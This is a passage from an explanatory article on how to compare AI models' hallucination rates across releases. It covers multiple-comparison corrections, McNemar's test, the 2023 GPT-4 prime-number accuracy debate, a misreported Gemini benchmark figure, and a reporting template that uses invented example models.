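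The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 42 topics, a topic would need a *p* below 0.0012. The result for the Terns, at 0.0045 before rounding, would remain significant as one of up to 11 comparisons. Comparisons across several reasoning efforts or denominators must also be counted, even if only the worst result is reported. The correction makes real changes harder to detect, which is another reason to choose one main comparison in advance and treat the rest as leads to check on new questions.

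### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

A highly significant result can still be misleading if the questions are badly chosen. In July 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of two OpenAI models in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* One test gave the models 500 prime numbers and asked whether each was prime. GPT-4 answered 97.6 percent correctly in March and 2.4 percent in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Fortune described the change in a headline (Confino, 2023) as ChatGPT going from 98 percent to "just 2%" on a simple math problem.

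Chance can't explain GPT-4's drop from 488 correct answers in March to 12 in June, because McNemar's χ² is at least 453 however much the two sets of errors overlap.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that every number in the test was prime. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite" (not prime). The older GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor judged all four versions "equally awful" at the task. *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be* reports that they also tried the models on numbers that weren't prime and got far better results.

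The effect of the question set is easy to calculate. Suppose one model answers "prime" 97.6 percent of the time, whatever the number, and another does so 2.4 percent of the time:

| Numbers in the test | Mostly answers "prime" | Mostly answers "composite" |
|---|---|---|
| All prime | 97.6% correct | 2.4% correct |
| All composite | 2.4% correct | 97.6% correct |
| Half of each | 50% correct | 50% correct |

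The same test with 500 composite numbers would have shown a large improvement. Only about 11 percent of the whole numbers below 20,000 are prime, so the second model would also have answered more accurately on numbers picked at random from that range.

The reply probably doesn't explain the whole fall in accuracy. A later version of the paper also tested composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84 percent in March to 51 percent in June. Always answering "composite" would score 50 percent on an equal mix of primes and composites, which is close to the June figure, but the March figure is too high for a model that always answers "prime". Chen, Zaharia and Zou attribute part of the fall to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step.

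In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said there was no evidence that the model had lost capability. They said it only responded differently to certain prompts, so users needed slightly different ones. That is a fair answer to the headlines about lost ability, but a fabrication rate measures what a model does with the prompts it is given. If a company's software always sends the same prompt and starts getting false answers, the new version is worse for that company.

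Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse and suspected that people were noticing more of its flaws as the novelty wore off. He was more troubled that the model changed without release notes while developers were building software on it. Testers can avoid undocumented changes by requesting a dated version of the model, if the provider offers one.

### Gemini 4 Carbon and the 4.2 percent

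*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, November 2026) attributes the figure to AA-Omniscience v1.1 and presents it as how often Google's model hallucinates on factual questions. The article doesn't state the model's reasoning effort or the rate's denominator.

That doesn't match the 11 percent that the test's own publisher gives Carbon. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the model with a rate of 4 percent is Carbon's predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon:

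| High reasoning effort | Accuracy | Hallucination rate (share of non-correct responses) | Error rate over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 4.6% |

The last column follows from the other two. Voss most likely gave Carbon the rate that belongs to Argon. Alternatively, Artificial Analysis may have later tested Carbon at a lower effort setting and got 4.2 percent, in which case the number would be right for that setting but not for the one in the launch results. Naming the effort setting would have shown which explanation is correct.

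Most people would read the headline's "hallucinates 4.2% of the time" as a share of all questions. By coincidence, that reading is nearly right, because Carbon gave false answers to about 4.6 percent of them. A careful reader who knew the benchmark's denominator would convert the figure to 4.2 percent of 42 percent, or 1.8 percent of all questions, which is less accurate.

Another headline, in Martindale (2026), *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, calls Carbon the frontier model "least likely to hallucinate". At high effort, Carbon had the second-lowest rate, after Argon. Its rate was far below those of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both at 50 percent, but Artificial Analysis ran those two at "max" effort. Each developer chooses its own effort labels, so one company's "high" and another's "max" aren't on a common scale.

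### A reporting template

The table below reports the comparison of the two Terns, with invented details filled in:

| | Tern 1 | Tern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Main rate and margin, chosen in advance | Error rate over all questions, 1 point | Same |
| Model version | March 2 | September 10 |
| Date of run | September 14 | September 14 |
| Reasoning effort, temperature, tools | High, 0.6, none | Same |
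| Prompt | Version 3, allows declining | Same |
| Question set | Version 2, 3,000 questions, no groups | Same |
| Runs per question, missing responses | 1, none | 1, none |
| Case definition | Version 2, answer contradicts the key | Same |
| Grader version | August 3 | August 3 |
| Grader's sensitivity and specificity | 0.90 and 0.98 | 0.89 and 0.98 |
| Correct | 1,900 | 1,950 |
| Partly correct | 60 | 60 |
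| Wrong | 530 | 580 |
| Abstained | 510 | 410 |
| Claims per answer | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong for this release only | 130 | 180 |
| Rise in the main rate | | 1.7 points (95% interval 0.5 to 2.8) |
| Number of comparisons made | | 1 |
| Breaks in series | New grader on August 3 | None |
| Overlap results | 505 wrong with the old grader, 530 with the new one (ratio 1.05) | Not graded with the old one |

Readers can use the four outcome counts to calculate that the error rate over attempts rose from 21.3 to 22.4 percent, and that errors rose from 48 to 55 percent of non-correct responses. Tern 2 gave 50 more correct answers and 50 more wrong ones, so the net score didn't change.

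The last two rows are for readers who remember the 16.8 percent that the tester would have published for Tern 1 before August. Tern 2's 19.3 percent is 2.5 points higher, but 0.8 points of that difference come from the new grader.

For a test of long answers, the row for claims should give the average number per answer, and the report should also give the number of false claims and the number of answers that contain at least one. According to an author checklist included in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), authors should explain how they calculated their error bars and which sources of variation these cover, such as the choice of questions or the randomness of a run, and should avoid symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values. If 2 of 100 answers are false, the usual formula gives an interval from −0.7 to 4.7 percent. Wilson's method, which allows for small counts,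 gives 0.6 to 7.0 percent.

### Judging someone else's claim

A reader can judge a published comparison by filling in the same table from the report and seeing which rows stay empty, as almost all of them would for Voss's headline. The reader needs the accuracy or the outcome counts to convert the rate, and the versions and the effort to repeat the test. If the older figure comes from an earlier article and there is no row for breaks, the reader should check whether the benchmark or its grader has changed since.

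Few reports include the number of questions that only one release got wrong, but the totals are sometimes enough. If two releases gave *W* and *W*′ wrong answers to the same questions, at most *W* + *W*′ questions can have been wrong for only one of them, so

χ² ≥ (*W*′ − *W*)² / (*W*′ + *W*)

For the Terns, this minimum is 50²/1,110, or 2.3 (*p* = 0.13). A reader with only the Terns' totals couldn't tell whether the rise was real.

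The same calculation shows a clear rise in wrong answers from Argon to Carbon. Both ran once at high effort on the same 3,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis names one grader for the test. The published rates imply about 62 wrong answers for Argon and 139 for Carbon, so χ² is at least 29. Even if every figure was rounded in the least favorable direction, χ² is at least 17 and the lower end of the 95 percent interval for the rise is just above 1 percentage point.

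The row for the grader's error rates is blank. Carbon's additional correct answers gave the grader more chances to mark a correct answer as an error, but this can't explain much of the rise. Even if all of Argon's recorded errors were really correct answers, the grader would be marking only about 4 percent of correct answers as errors. At that rate, Carbon's 10 extra correct answers per 100 questions would account for about 0.4 points of the 2.5-point rise in its error rate.

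Carbon therefore very probably fabricates more often than Argon at high effort, by a margin that many users would care about. But it also answers 10 percent more of the questions correctly, so Argon is the better choice only if a false answer does more than about four times as much harm as a correct one does good.
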